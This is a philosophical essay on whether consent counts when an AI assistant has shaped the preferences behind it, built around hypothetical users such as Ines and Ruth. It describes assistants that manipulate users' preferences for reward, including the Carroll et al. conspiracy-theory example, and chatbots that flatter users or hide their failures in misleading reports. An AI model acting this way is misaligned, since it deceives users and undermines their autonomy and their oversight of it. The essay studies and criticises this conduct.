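Later approval can be a poor guide even when nobody has manipulated anyone. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a harmless example. Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema, expects to be glad the next day of having worked, and concludes that working is the right choice. A fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a baby may also correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it, but this is a bad reason to have a baby at fourteen.

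Harman argues that the girl's later gladness can be reasonable, contrary to the usual explanation that it would be irrational or misinformed. A mother can reasonably be glad that her child exists, because she loves that particular child, while knowing that her life would have gone better if she had waited. At fourteen, the girl does not yet love that child. So expecting to reasonably want something later does not always mean that one should want it now. The girl's prediction would also fail to settle the matter because, if she waited and had a different child in her twenties, she would be glad of that too.

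Harman still thinks expected gladness is usually good evidence about what to do, because we are usually glad of things that turned out well. It is not good evidence if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

The last condition bears on Ines's case. Harman gives the example of someone who doesn't mind being lazy and enjoys challenging authority. She expects that joining the Army Reserves would make her tough and respectful, and that she would then value those traits. Harman thinks this expectation is no reason to enlist. In December, Ines probably finds it hard to identify with the woman who would have fought for the post and gone to choir practice on the way home. Her gladness shows that she has settled into her new life, but it is weak evidence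 that she chose well in January.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, replies that Harman goes too far in discounting later approval. Howard focuses mainly on parents, who change their children's values all the time and often rely on the child's later approval. A child who hates piano lessons may come to love music because of them, and it would be odd if her approval of the lessons then counted for nothing merely because they had shaped it.

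Howard agrees that predicted approval cannot justify a decision by itself. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient abandon one philosophical belief for another. The psychiatrist defends the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it, but he can explain why she will be glad only by saying that he treated her. Howard retells a supposedly true story in which an old circus clown warmly recalls his father breaking his legs so that he would walk comically. Howard points out that the injury took away most of the clown's other options, so his approval may be a way of coping with those that were left.

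Howard's solution is to compare the person's likely attitude under each option. An act has some justification if she would reasonably be glad it was done and would reasonably have regretted it not being done. If she would be glad either way, the decision needs grounds other than her attitudes.

This test separates two changes that Ines judged together in December. In January she already wished she cared less about promotion, so without the coaching she would probably have gone on regretting her ambition. That supports the change she asked for. But if she had stayed in the choir, she would presumably have been glad of that too, so her approval of life without it does not support that change. The test is hard to apply because it depends on how Ines would have felt if she had never used the assistant, which nobody can observe.

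### During the change

A third possibility is to ask the person for consent while her values are changing. In medicine and ordinary life, people can already stop something they earlier allowed. Dougherty (2013) asks why in *Fickle consent*. Alfred has asked a friend to pierce his ear, but he loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve and will later say that the piercing would have been fine, but still must not pierce the ear. Alfred's present refusal overrides both his past consent and the approval his friend expects later.

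This rule is hard to explain by appeal to autonomy. If the friend acted on Alfred's earlier decision, Alfred's own choice would still govern his life, and people do hold one another to past decisions when they have made promises. Treating each stage of a person's life as a separate individual with its own veto does not explain the rule either, because it would then be wrong to tattoo a willing customer who was bound to dislike the tattoo in ten years.

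Dougherty's explanation is that a rule favouring present refusal serves people better than the alternatives:

- People make mistakes and learn, so they need to be able to take consent back. Giving someone unwanted access to one's body or home is usually worse than missing out on something one would have liked.
- It is easier to find out whether a person refuses now than to reconstruct what she agreed to earlier. An asker can check by asking her, while memories of earlier conversations are often unreliable or disputed.

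If Ines had said in June that she wanted the coaching to stop, the company could not have answered that she had agreed to a year of it. The argument gives much less support to the idea that her silence in June, or even an enthusiastic yes, would have made everything up to then acceptable. Dougherty's reasons explain why people need a reliable way to keep others out, and that does not require present agreement to have the same force as present refusal. Dougherty also hopes that people's values will tend to improve as they change, because experience brings wisdom. That hope is less secure if the experience is a product whose maker benefits from continued use.

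The rule applies only to a refusal made in a suitable state of mind, and people disagree about which states of mind are suitable. In Homer, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without going to them. They rightly ignore his pleas to be released, because the song has driven him mad. The philosopher Andy Egan imagined subtler Sirens, whose song leaves Odysseus perfectly calm and rational but makes him want to spend his life listening to it instead of going home. Dougherty thinks the sailors must untie him in this case, since otherwise they are holding a rational man against his will. When Dougherty put the case to a conference audience, they voted 27 to 10 that the sailors could keep him tied up.

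Odysseus's case resembles that of an assistant that changes its user's preferences without impairing her reasoning, but the assistant's case is easier to handle. The sailors can protect the earlier Odysseus only by restraining the present one, while a company can stop coaching a user without restraining her. If Ines had asked in January for the coaching to end if she ever left the choir, the company could have ended it in September over her objections. She might have been annoyed, but nobody would have held her captive. Respecting her present refusal of coaching does not require the company to supply coaching whenever she wants it.

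Chwang discusses John Davis's defence of subsequent consent as a rare exception to the general hostility towards it. Davis rejects the assumption that only current preferences matter for autonomy. If a person's earlier and later preferences conflict, he looks for her own further preference about which should prevail. A patient losing her mental capacity may have formed that preference before her decline, and a child gaining capacity may form it afterwards. Ines's capacity neither rose nor fell, and she never said whether her earlier or later preferences should prevail, so Davis's approach could have settled her case only if someone had asked her before the year began.

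### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Deciding whose permission counts is similar to a choice faced by anyone who builds an AI assistant. Training requires a measure of success, which has to reflect somebody's preferences at some time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this choice mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model of decision-making, each action earns a score, called a reward, and the system looks for the course of action with the highest total. In their model, the system's actions can also change the person whose preferences set the scores.

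In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such material, so the first exposure counts as -100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more, so each later exposure counts as +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original state. If doing nothing counts as 0 for the original Bob, a system that shows him conspiracy theories at each of H steps, and that counts his satisfaction as he goes, earns

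-100 + 100 × (H - 1) = 100 × (H - 2).

The total is negative for one step, zero for two, and positive for any larger number. So a system that plans more than two steps ahead will convert Bob, even though he objects at the start. The table compares this standard with two others, one that applies Bob's starting preferences to every step and one that applies his final preferences.

| Steps | Bob judges as he goes | The starting Bob judges every step | The final Bob judges every step |
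|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -100 | -100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | -200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | -300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | -1,000 | +1,000 |

The three columns roughly correspond to concurrent, prior and subsequent consent. If a system is judged by satisfaction at the time, it has a reason to accept one bad evening in exchange for many good ones. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the original one. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the best long-run average score after it is higher than the best available without it.

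Judging by Bob's final preferences is worse, because it ignores his original objection and gives the system an incentive to convert him even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think this standard resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot trained this way can learn to win approval by flattering people or hiding information from them.

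Judging by Bob's starting preferences gives the right answer in the table, since the system does best by leaving him alone. But if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the same standard leads it to keep him a conspiracy theorist. If he loses interest in conspiracies, the system will try to revive that interest. Asking him again every month may not help, because if he still believes in them he will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even when he would otherwise have come to question them.

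Serving a person's starting preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though he doesn't expect poetry to make him happy. He never gets round to it, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet he will hate the life, which is scored as a loss of 10 points at every step. A system that serves the original Derek will push him into poetry and keep him there, because it counts what he originally wanted and not his later misery.

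Another option is the standard of natural preference shifts from Section 2, which uses the preferences the person would have had without the system. It allows for someone's values changing after he first logs on, but it rules out some good changes and fails for Derek. Without the system he would go on wanting to be a poet, so this standard also implies that the assistant should push him into a life he will hate.

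Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all. Three more are variations on the ones above:

- Judge by satisfaction at the time, but forbid the system to alter the path the person's preferences would have taken without it. In most of their examples this leaves the system nothing to do.
- Plan only one step ahead, so that the system cannot exploit its effect on later preferences. This rules out some manipulation, but a system can still choose clickbait that pays off immediately and damages the user's trust later.
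- Pick one set of preferences as the correct one and serve it throughout. Somebody then has to decide which set is correct, and the case of Derek shows that a system may still lead a person away from the preferences it serves.

These examples are tiny and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers, so they do not show how often real assistants would behave this way. But they are counterexamples, and one is enough to show that a standard is not always safe.

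### Requiring every possible self to agree

Under the eighth standard, the system may follow a course of action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call such a course "unambiguously desirable". If several courses qualify, the system must choose one that it could not improve under one set of preferences without making it worse under another.

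Giving every possible self a veto is the most cautious answer to the question of which self has authority. It would allow a reminder to take a medicine that every version of the patient wants to take, but it often allows nothing. The original Bob rates any exposure to conspiracy theories as worse than none, so the system must leave him alone. Most people would want that for Bob, but the same rule would probably have forbidden Ines's coaching, because she could have become a senior partner who loves her job and would be appalled at giving up evenings for birthday dinners.

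The rule also gives a veto to versions of a person that nobody would trust. If the assistant could have turned Ines into a fanatic, the fanatic's preferences count too, and they might block a change that every sensible version of her would welcome. Doing nothing is also not neutral for someone who is unhappy with her values. Carroll and colleagues concede that the rule is conservative, and suggest that where it permits nothing, developers should ask whether to build the system.

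They draw a broader lesson by applying the same numbers to a different case. Suppose the action is taking Bob swimming, which he dreads the first time and loves from then on. The first outing still scores -100 and each later one +100, yet most people would think a friend did well to persuade him. So no rule based only on how each self scores each action can distinguish the good influence from the bad. The model also has no direct way to record what Bob thinks about how his preferences change, and that information might help to separate the two cases.

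Carroll and colleagues see some hope here, because people help friends and children whose preferences are changing, and often do it acceptably, without a theory of which self to serve.

### Many small consents

Section 1 mentioned the murder pills, which lead Gandhi by small steps to values he would have refused at the start. In Scott Alexander's (2012) post, later republished as *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope*, Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would immediately turn him into an unstoppable murderer, but accepts the same sum to take one that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill.

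Suppose the original Gandhi is willing to go down to 95 per cent and no further. He takes five pills and has five million dollars for charity. But the man who decides about the sixth pill is no longer the original Gandhi. He cares slightly less about pacifism, and 90 per cent looks acceptable to him. If every Gandhi is comfortable with losing five more points, the sequence runs as follows:

| Pills taken | Reluctance to kill | Lowest level this Gandhi accepts | Money received |
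|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | $0 |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | $5 million |
| 10 | 90% | 85% | $10 million |
| 50 | 50% | 45% | $50 million |
| 100 | 0% | (none left) | $100 million |

After a hundred pills, Gandhi has the values he refused to accept for one million dollars. Accepting each small change does not amount to accepting the total change. The original Gandhi accepts becoming the 95 per cent Gandhi, who accepts becoming the 90 per cent Gandhi, but the original does not accept becoming the 90 per cent Gandhi.

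Refusing the first pill would be safe, but it seems excessive, since the first few pills do a lot of good and little harm. Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit himself to stopping at five, for example by giving his most valued possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The original Gandhi has to make this commitment, because a Gandhi who had fallen to 95 per cent would be just as sincere in setting his own limit at 90. The commitment gives the earlier self authority over the later one, and whether a person may bind herself irrevocably in this way is a separate and harder question.

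Ines could have given up her choir in the same way. She misses one practice in March for a friend's birthday and two in April. By June she goes only when she has no other invitation, and in September she stops. She makes each decision herself, and each is reasonable given how much the choir means to her by then. If the assistant had proposed in January that she give up the choir, she would have refused. The company can truthfully say that she agreed every time, but nobody asked her whether she agreed to the overall change.

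Unlike Gandhi, she isn't told in advance what percentage of her old values she will lose in an evening. Gandhi's pills also all push in one direction, whereas in ordinary life one friend's influence may offset another's. In this respect, an assistant that pursues the same goal every day for a year is more like the pills than most human influences are.

Still, a change is not necessarily wrong just because the person would have refused all of it at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* observes that love changes people little by little. No single step, such as a smile, a coffee or a dinner, transforms anyone. A bachelor who would have laughed at the idea of marriage may be happily married three years later, and few people would say that he needed to consent to the whole sequence before the first coffee. If his case is legitimate and Gandhi's is not,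 the reason must lie in how each step changed them. The bachelor was getting to know someone and could judge her for himself at each meeting, while the pills altered Gandhi's judgement without giving him any reason to change it.

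## Consent based on preferences that the asking system shaped

Ruth translates technical manuals. In April she connects an AI assistant to her inbox, and it drafts replies to clients for her to approve. By October she has come to enjoy having so little to decide. The assistant then asks whether it may choose which jobs to accept, set her prices and answer invitations without checking with her. She understands the question, nobody has threatened her, and she gladly says yes.

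Ruth, like Ines, is hypothetical. Her consent looks better than Ines's because she answers a clear question about a particular permission. But six months with the assistant helped make her someone who would say yes, and the company behind it now wants to rely on her answer. Philosophers have argued about this kind of consent since the 1980s, mostly in cases of oppression that don't involve software. Most accept that sincere consent can be weaker than it looks, but they disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different conclusions about Ruth's consent.

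### The fox and the self-denying wife

In the fable, a fox wants some grapes, finds that he can't reach them, and tells himself that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster made him the standard example of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, not because he has learned anything about how they taste.

Enoch narrows the idea of adaptive preference, since many people who settle for second best have not changed their preferences. Suppose a teenager would most like to be a great composer, then a philosopher, and least of all a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose and studies philosophy, but her ranking stays the same. She has an adaptive preference only if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and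 consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, makes the same distinction for a gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. If he dates women because he would otherwise lose the community, he is weighing one good against another. His preference is adaptive if he comes to prefer relationships with women regardless of how they affect his place in the community.

Adapting is often sensible, because longing for the impossible makes people miserable, but Enoch still finds something irrational in it. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to get yourself to believe it but no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the teenager's peace of mind gives her a reason to prefer philosophy but doesn't show that philosophy is the better life. This kind of irrationality does not invalidate consent, however, so you are not stealing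 her piano if she lets you take it because she no longer cares about music.

Consent looks much weaker in the case of a wife who eats less than she needs so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, an example Enoch takes from reports about South Asia. She grew up among people who expect this of wives, but she also prefers it and wants to be the kind of woman who prefers it. If her husband takes food from her plate with her permission, it is hard to believe that her permission is enough to make this legitimate, even though she is sincere and knows what she is agreeing to.

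Harry Frankfurt's influential account of the will implies that a desire is less fully a person's own if she would rather not have it, as when a smoker wishes she did not crave cigarettes. The wife's desires do not have this defect, because they all agree. Enoch thinks their agreement may only show how deep the oppression goes.

The fault cannot lie in what she wants, either. A woman in an equal society, under no pressure, might go without food for her husband out of love, and that would be her own choice. And if somebody used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the good ones would still not be fully that person's own. The fault must therefore lie in how the preference was formed.

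### Preferences shaped by injustice

Enoch's argument about consent runs as follows:

1. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible mainly because people need this power in order to live lives of their own making.
2. A choice contributes to a life of the person's own making only if the preferences behind it are, to a sufficient degree, her own.
3. If an injustice towards her has shaped a preference in the appropriate way, that preference is not fully her own, even if she endorses it.
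4. So consent that rests on such a preference may lack the full force of consent.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Enoch defends it by asking whether the wife is the author of her life when she gives up another meal. She is acting on a wish she has only because other people wronged her, so they are still indirectly deciding for her. In the terms of Section 1, she lacks non-alienation but keeps her sovereignty, since she still has the final say over what she eats.

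A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it contributed to the preference. Not every causal link counts, which is why the premise includes the words "in the appropriate way". Suppose a kidnapper locks someone for years in a room that happens to contain a piano, and the captive comes to love playing it. Nobody would doubt after the captive's release that this love is their own, because although the kidnapping led to it, the fact that the kidnapping was unjust played no part.

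The argument also covers people who have never suffered oppression. If somebody lied to the teenager about her musical talent, and she came to prefer philosophy as a result, her permission to take the piano may not have its full force. Enoch thinks this is so even if the person who takes the piano didn't tell the lie. A stranger may have no way of knowing about the lie, which may excuse them. A company whose own assistant shaped its user's preferences has a much weaker excuse, if any.

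Enoch's objection to Mill, who thought it decisive that the women in Mormon polygamous marriages took part voluntarily, can be made more exact by separating two cases. Mill observed that custom taught women to think marriage essential, so many would rather be one of several wives than not be a wife at all. If this means that polygamy was the best option a woman had, her preference was not adaptive, and a state that forbade the marriage would have taken that option away. But she agreed only to be a third wife instead of staying single, not to having no other options. If instead unjust treatment had led her to prefer polygamy even to an equal marriage, her consent did not express her autonomy. In both cases, showing that she consented left more to discuss.

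Enoch thinks the argument gives a state little licence to intervene, because outsiders can rarely tell which description fits a particular woman, intervention often does harm, and overruling her would still violate her sovereignty. A flaw in her consent removes one reason against interfering but is not itself a reason to interfere.

### The activist and the contented society

Pettigrew doubts that injustice is the right thing to look for. Consider a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on solving his own problems. He cannot stop the street attacks or police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years he comes to love working with them, and the work gives his life much of its meaning. Even if he could now end the homophobia alone, he would choose to do it with his friends.

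His preference is adaptive, because he acquired it when oppression made acting alone impossible. Enoch's criterion seems to imply that the preference is not fully his. Pettigrew is reluctant to say so, and most readers probably will be too.

Enoch could reply that the activist resembles the kidnapped pianist. If a flood had forced the activist to work with his neighbours, he might have come to love collective effort just as much, so the injustice was incidental. Enoch also allows a person to make a preference her own through a later, informed endorsement, provided that the endorsement is not itself a product of the injustice (Section 3 discussed the difficulties of later endorsement). These replies may save the verdict, but the first depends heavily on the phrase "in the appropriate way", which Enoch admits he cannot fully explain.

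The other objection is that the criterion may be circular. Pettigrew imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others and the roles open to men reward looking after oneself. The women grow up somewhat altruistic and the men somewhat selfish, though neither to an unreasonable degree, and everyone finds a role that suits them. One sign of an unjust society is that people do not get what they want, leaving aside any wants that the injustice has distorted. Everyone in this society gets what they want, so to judge whether it is unjust we need to know whether it has distorted their wants. But by Enoch's criterion, that depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter.

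We can avoid the circularity when we can recognise an injustice without asking what anyone prefers. For example, the wife is malnourished in a house with plenty of food, and the teenager's adviser lied to her. Enoch relies on clear cases like these. Ruth's case is closer to that of the contented society, because her assistant makes her want to delegate and then satisfies that want, and she doesn't notice that she lacks anything. The criterion is therefore hardest to apply to a well-made commercial product, whose maker has a strong incentive to keep the user content.

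### Room to make up one's own mind

Since 2024 Pettigrew has tried to identify the bad ways of acquiring a preference. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Pettigrew 2026) sorts the mechanisms by which people form preferences into those that can support effective consent and those that cannot. A shorter essay of the same name on the American Philosophical Association's blog illustrates the division with four cases.

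Pettigrew considers two cases. In the first, you offer a guest an ornament from your shelf because you always want others to have what they want. You became like this in a family that punished you for seeking anything for yourself. Wanting only what your family allowed was safer than pretending to, since you might slip up if you were pretending. In the second, you agree to a risky operation because every film, school lesson and political speech you have encountered taught you that an unproductive life is worthless. Pettigrew thinks the guest should not take the ornament, and that the surgeon who operates does not act well.

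Holt, by contrast, never wanted children but has one because of pressure from a partner and a society that penalises childless people. Raising the child changes how Holt sees the work of parenting. Games that once looked dull and repetitive become a way to bond, and correcting the child becomes a way to help it find out who it wants to be. If Holt later agrees to have another child, that consent is fully effective, even though Holt would never have wanted children without unjust pressure. Pettigrew compares Holt to a woman in an Iris Murdoch example who thinks her daughter-in-law vulgar and noisy but, after patient reflection, comes to find her spontaneous and gay.

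Holt looked closely at a child, and Murdoch's woman at her daughter-in-law, and each came to value what they saw. According to Pettigrew, such attention leaves a person room to make up her own mind. The punishing family left almost no room, because any other preference was dangerous. The society in the surgery case left some room but withheld the resources a person needs to use it, above all access to other ways of thinking.

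This gives a meaning to the phrase that Enoch left undefined. The activist's preference would be his own because he came to love collective work by doing it. It would also explain why the bachelor in Section 3, who fell in love step by step, differs from Gandhi with his pills.

Pettigrew, however, asks only about unjust social pressure, and sets aside pressure from just societies and from non-social sources. A software company may not be committing an injustice, so applying the account to Ruth extends it beyond Pettigrew's question. Attention is also easier to steer than these examples suggest. Ruth sees only the parts of her working life that the assistant selects for her, whereas Holt spends every day with a whole child, including its tantrums.

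### Influence that has to stay hidden

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that adaptive preferences are faulty because the influence that shapes them is hidden, an explanation that needs no theory of injustice. For Colburn, an autonomous person decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. She need not have reflected on her values, as long as she would endorse them if she did. But that reflection must be independent, and covert influence destroys independence.

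On Colburn's strict definition, an influence is covert if it can explain why a person wants something only as long as she does not know that it does. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience leaves wanting ice cream. They would say that they fancy something cold and sweet. If they learn about the frames, they may still want ice cream, but the frames can no longer explain a sincere and untroubled desire for it. Either they now have some other reason for wanting it, or they regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

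An influence is not covert just because the person fails to notice it. People rarely notice what makes them hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy. But the fox is covertly influenced in Colburn's sense, because he could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he saw that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

The definition also separates the fox from someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can get. Elster called this character planning and thought it harmless, and Colburn agrees because the planner knows what she is doing. She could even hire an expert in hidden persuasion to change her tastes, as long as she openly decides to do so. Ines did roughly this in January, although losing the choir was not part of her plan.

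In 2011 Colburn claimed only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, goes further, claiming that preferences are authentic exactly when they have no covert explanation, and that only the satisfaction of authentic preferences makes a person's life go better. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's original argument does not show that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Some everyday cases make that reply attractive. A woman may love her husband partly because his laugh resembles her father's, and the charm might fade if she noticed. Few people would say this spoils her consent to marry him. Concealment seems more troubling when somebody arranges it to get the consent.

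### Three versions of Ruth

People hand over more to an AI system as they get used to it. *DoubleAgents* (2025) studied an AI system that plans work and sends emails for organisers. Participants rated their reliance on it at 4.90 out of 7 at first and 5.75 later. They attributed the rise to the system's behaviour becoming more predictable, but they remained as wary as before about letting it write clarification emails. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, its staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times when using Claude Code, its programming agent, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users allow it more freedom.

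These figures may reflect trust that the systems have earned, but people would also check less if a system had made them prefer not to check. Counting interventions cannot distinguish the two explanations. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of which tasks people would hand to AI agents, calls for studies that follow users over time to see whether they keep the same limits on an agent's authority after it has served them well.

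Suppose, then, that Ruth's fondness for delegating arose in one of three ways:

- For months she read the assistant's drafts and compared its choices with her own. They were usually as good, and sometimes better.
- The assistant sent her cheerful weekly reports of the jobs that had gone well. It left out the clients it had annoyed and the well-paid work it had missed.
- The company made deciding for herself tedious. Delegating took one tap, while choosing a job herself meant going through six screens of questions.

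In each version she says yes in October with the same sincerity. The table applies each criterion to her consent.

| How Ruth came to like delegating | Enoch: did an injustice to her shape the preference? | Pettigrew: did she have the room and resources to make up her own mind? | Colburn: does the explanation depend on her not knowing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She checked its work | No, so her consent stands | Yes, so her consent stands | No, so her consent stands |
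| It hid its failures | Yes, it misled her, so her consent is weaker | She lacked the information, so her consent is weaker | Yes, so her consent is weaker |
| Deciding for herself was tedious | Only if the company owed her an easier way | She had somewhat less room, so her consent is somewhat weaker | It depends on what she tells herself |

The criteria differ over the six screens but not over the honest record or the doctored one. Under Enoch's criterion, consent fails only if we can separately identify a wrong. If Ruth had no right to a convenient menu, she suffered no injustice, and her consent is sound. One could answer that the company wronged her by steering her, but that brings back the circularity, because whether the steering wronged her seems to depend partly on whether she minds, and the steering influenced whether she minds.

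By Colburn's criterion, the validity of Ruth's consent depends on how she understands her own preference. If she says "I let it decide because those screens drive me mad", the influence is in the open. If she says that she never liked making decisions anyway, the influence is covert, as it is for the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The company could therefore repair her consent by announcing that it had made the screens slow to encourage delegation. If she still delegated to save time, nothing would be covert. Many people will feel that this lets the company off too easily, because it could disclose an unfair pressure and keep applying it.

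Pettigrew's account seems to handle this version best. The screens are a small penalty for wanting to choose, and they would remain one even if they were announced. But a few wasted minutes are far less serious than a family's punishments, so her consent loses only a little of its force. The account is vague, though, because nobody has said how much room is enough.

Influence through social cues is harder still to classify. *Knowledge Isn't Power* describes a social robot that got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own, and argues that people may be unable to resist such cues even when they know what the machine is doing. Suppose Ruth's assistant is warm and funny, she knows that designers made it so, and she delegates more because she likes it. Nobody has lied to her or hidden anything, so her consent seems to meet both Enoch's criterion and Colburn's.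 The only doubt is about how easily she could have resisted, and it is modest, since people also delegate to charming colleagues.

It also matters which decisions Ruth hands over. *Who's in Charge?* does not treat deference as harmful in itself, and it compares some lost skills to navigating by the stars, which nobody with GPS needs. It counts losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see her situation accurately, judge what matters to her or act on it. Ruth can forget how to format an invoice without being disempowered in this sense. Choosing her clients is different, because she works out what kind of working life she wants by making those choices.

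Ruth's consent also affects how well she can judge the next request. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the autonomy trap, in which people exercise their autonomy by consenting to systems that then narrow their later choices. Once the assistant picks the jobs, Ruth no longer sees the ones it refuses. When it asks in the spring whether it may also decide how much she works, she will have less information and less practice at making such decisions. In the version where she checked its work, she stops checking in October, so her good reasons for consenting the first time do not apply to the next request.

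### Asking whether she approves of her own preference

A careful company might ask Ruth whether the assistant may decide more, and also whether she is happy to have become a person who leaves such things to an assistant. Her answer to the second question would express a meta-preference, and her approval seems to show that the preference for leaving things to the assistant is really hers.

Approving of one's own preferences shows this only if the influence did not also produce the approval. Pettigrew describes how the gay man in the religious community might adapt one level at a time. He first comes to prefer relationships with women, because no others are open to him. He then comes to prefer being a man who prefers them, because the community does not let him be any other kind of man. This can continue until he approves of himself at every level, with each approval caused by the community's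 limits on his options.

Ruth's preferences could change in the same way without any oppression. She stops choosing her jobs, and with less practice she finds choosing more stressful. She starts to see herself as a relaxed person who doesn't fuss over details, and she likes being that way. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) calls the end point of such a process preference inversion, in which people come to experience dependence on AI as a preference rather than a lack. The paper offers this as a prediction of a theoretical model, so nobody yet knows how common it is. *Situating Vulnerability* describes how a user might, before reaching that point, stop forming her own reasons, tolerating indecision and consulting people who might disagree. Ruth would need to do all three to answer the further question well, so if she has stopped, asking her again would not provide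 an independent check on her first answer.

Sometimes a person's wishes about her own desires are the ones that have gone wrong. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to want to be obedient. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such rebellious desires. The reluctance is more plausibly her own, and her upbringing, or the lack of other options, produced the wish to be rid of it. A test that relied on her higher-level wishes would treat the reluctance as the foreign desire. Similarly, Ruth may feel briefly annoyed on learning that the assistant has turned down an old client, and then tell herself that she is being silly, but the annoyance may be the better guide to what she values.

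Conflict between the levels is therefore more informative than harmony. *Who's in Charge?* found users who sent messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that the AI had not influenced everything they cared about. If Ruth expresses no regret, she may have nothing to regret, or the AI may have influenced more of what she cares about.

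Following Pettigrew's account, a company that wanted to know could show Ruth everything the assistant decided in the past month, including what went badly, and have her choose her own jobs for a few weeks before asking her again. Her answer would be valuable because she had paid attention to the work again, so one question about the jobs would be enough.

### Whether the argument voids all consent

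Ruth might just as well have learned to like delegating from her parents, a good manager, or being tired. This brings back the objection from Section 1 that if we discounted consent because of how the preferences behind it were formed, we would discount nearly all consent. Pettigrew adds that there would then be very little presumption against interfering with anyone, and calls this prospect awful.

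None of the three criteria treats influence in itself as the problem. Enoch counts only injustices towards the person, and only where they shaped the preference in the relevant way, so a philosopher who might have been a composer keeps her full power to consent. Colburn objects only to influence that must stay hidden, and calls it a straw man to say that independence requires the absence of all influence. Pettigrew holds that nearly all preferences have outside sources, and that what matters is whether the person could still make up her own mind.

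A weaker form of the objection remains. Someone with a demanding theory of justice will find injustice behind a great many preferences. Colburn suspects that covert techniques are endemic in advertising, which would cast doubt on many ordinary purchases. Enoch accepts that many of our preferences may be less than fully autonomous, and regards this as a sad fact about politics, and perhaps about the human condition, that the theory has only revealed. That answer is reasonable, but it means these criteria cannot sort consent into valid and void. They give grounds for relying less heavily on some instances of consent than on others, especially when the decision is important and the person asking shaped the preferences behind it.

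How much this matters in practice depends on what happens when we don't rely on someone's consent. For the malnourished wife, outsiders may then intervene in her marriage, which threatens her sovereignty. With Ruth, as with Ines's coaching, the company can hold back without restraining anyone, by continuing to ask her before it refuses a client. She may find this irritating, with good reason if she checked the assistant's work for months. But she still has the last word on her jobs, prices and invitations, and the assistant can ask again.

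## Standing preferences, hypothetical consent and limits no one can waive

A liberal could answer that being able to ask Ruth again is enough. She is a competent adult, and if she still says yes after seeing her assistant's full record, nobody else is entitled to discount her answer. Defenders of this view can accept that one tap on a switch does not permit a year of influence. They can also agree that Ines's consent was weak, and propose to strengthen it by asking more of Ines.

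### The liberal argument

The argument opposes any requirement that somebody else would enforce:

1. Suppose a change in a person's values must pass some further test beyond her valid consent, such as having the right kind of history.
2. Somebody has to judge whether the change passes.
3. If the judge is someone else, that other person has the last word on what she may come to care about.
4. A competent adult should have the last word on her own values.
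5. So no further test is acceptable unless she applies it herself.

The fourth step rests on sovereignty, which can matter even when little is at stake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a daughter who won't pass the salt at dinner because she worries about her parent's health. The parent understands the risk and still wants the salt. The daughter takes over a decision that isn't hers, although she doesn't threaten any of the parent's deep commitments. A panel that approved only the changes in values that truly suited people would also take over their decisions, like the state in Section 1 that imposes a policy its citizen happens to agree with.

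The third step is weaker. A rule about when a company may rely on Ines's consent does not dictate what she should care about. The liberal can reply that such a rule also restricts buyers, because if no company may offer the coaching, Ines cannot have it. That reply has force against a ban on coaching, but much less against a ban on lying to customers.

Whether or not the third step is sound, the conclusion allows tests that the person applies herself. Ines could say in advance which changes to her values she would accept, and the company could ask her again at intervals. If nobody can ask her, others might work out what she would have said.

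### Preferences about being changed

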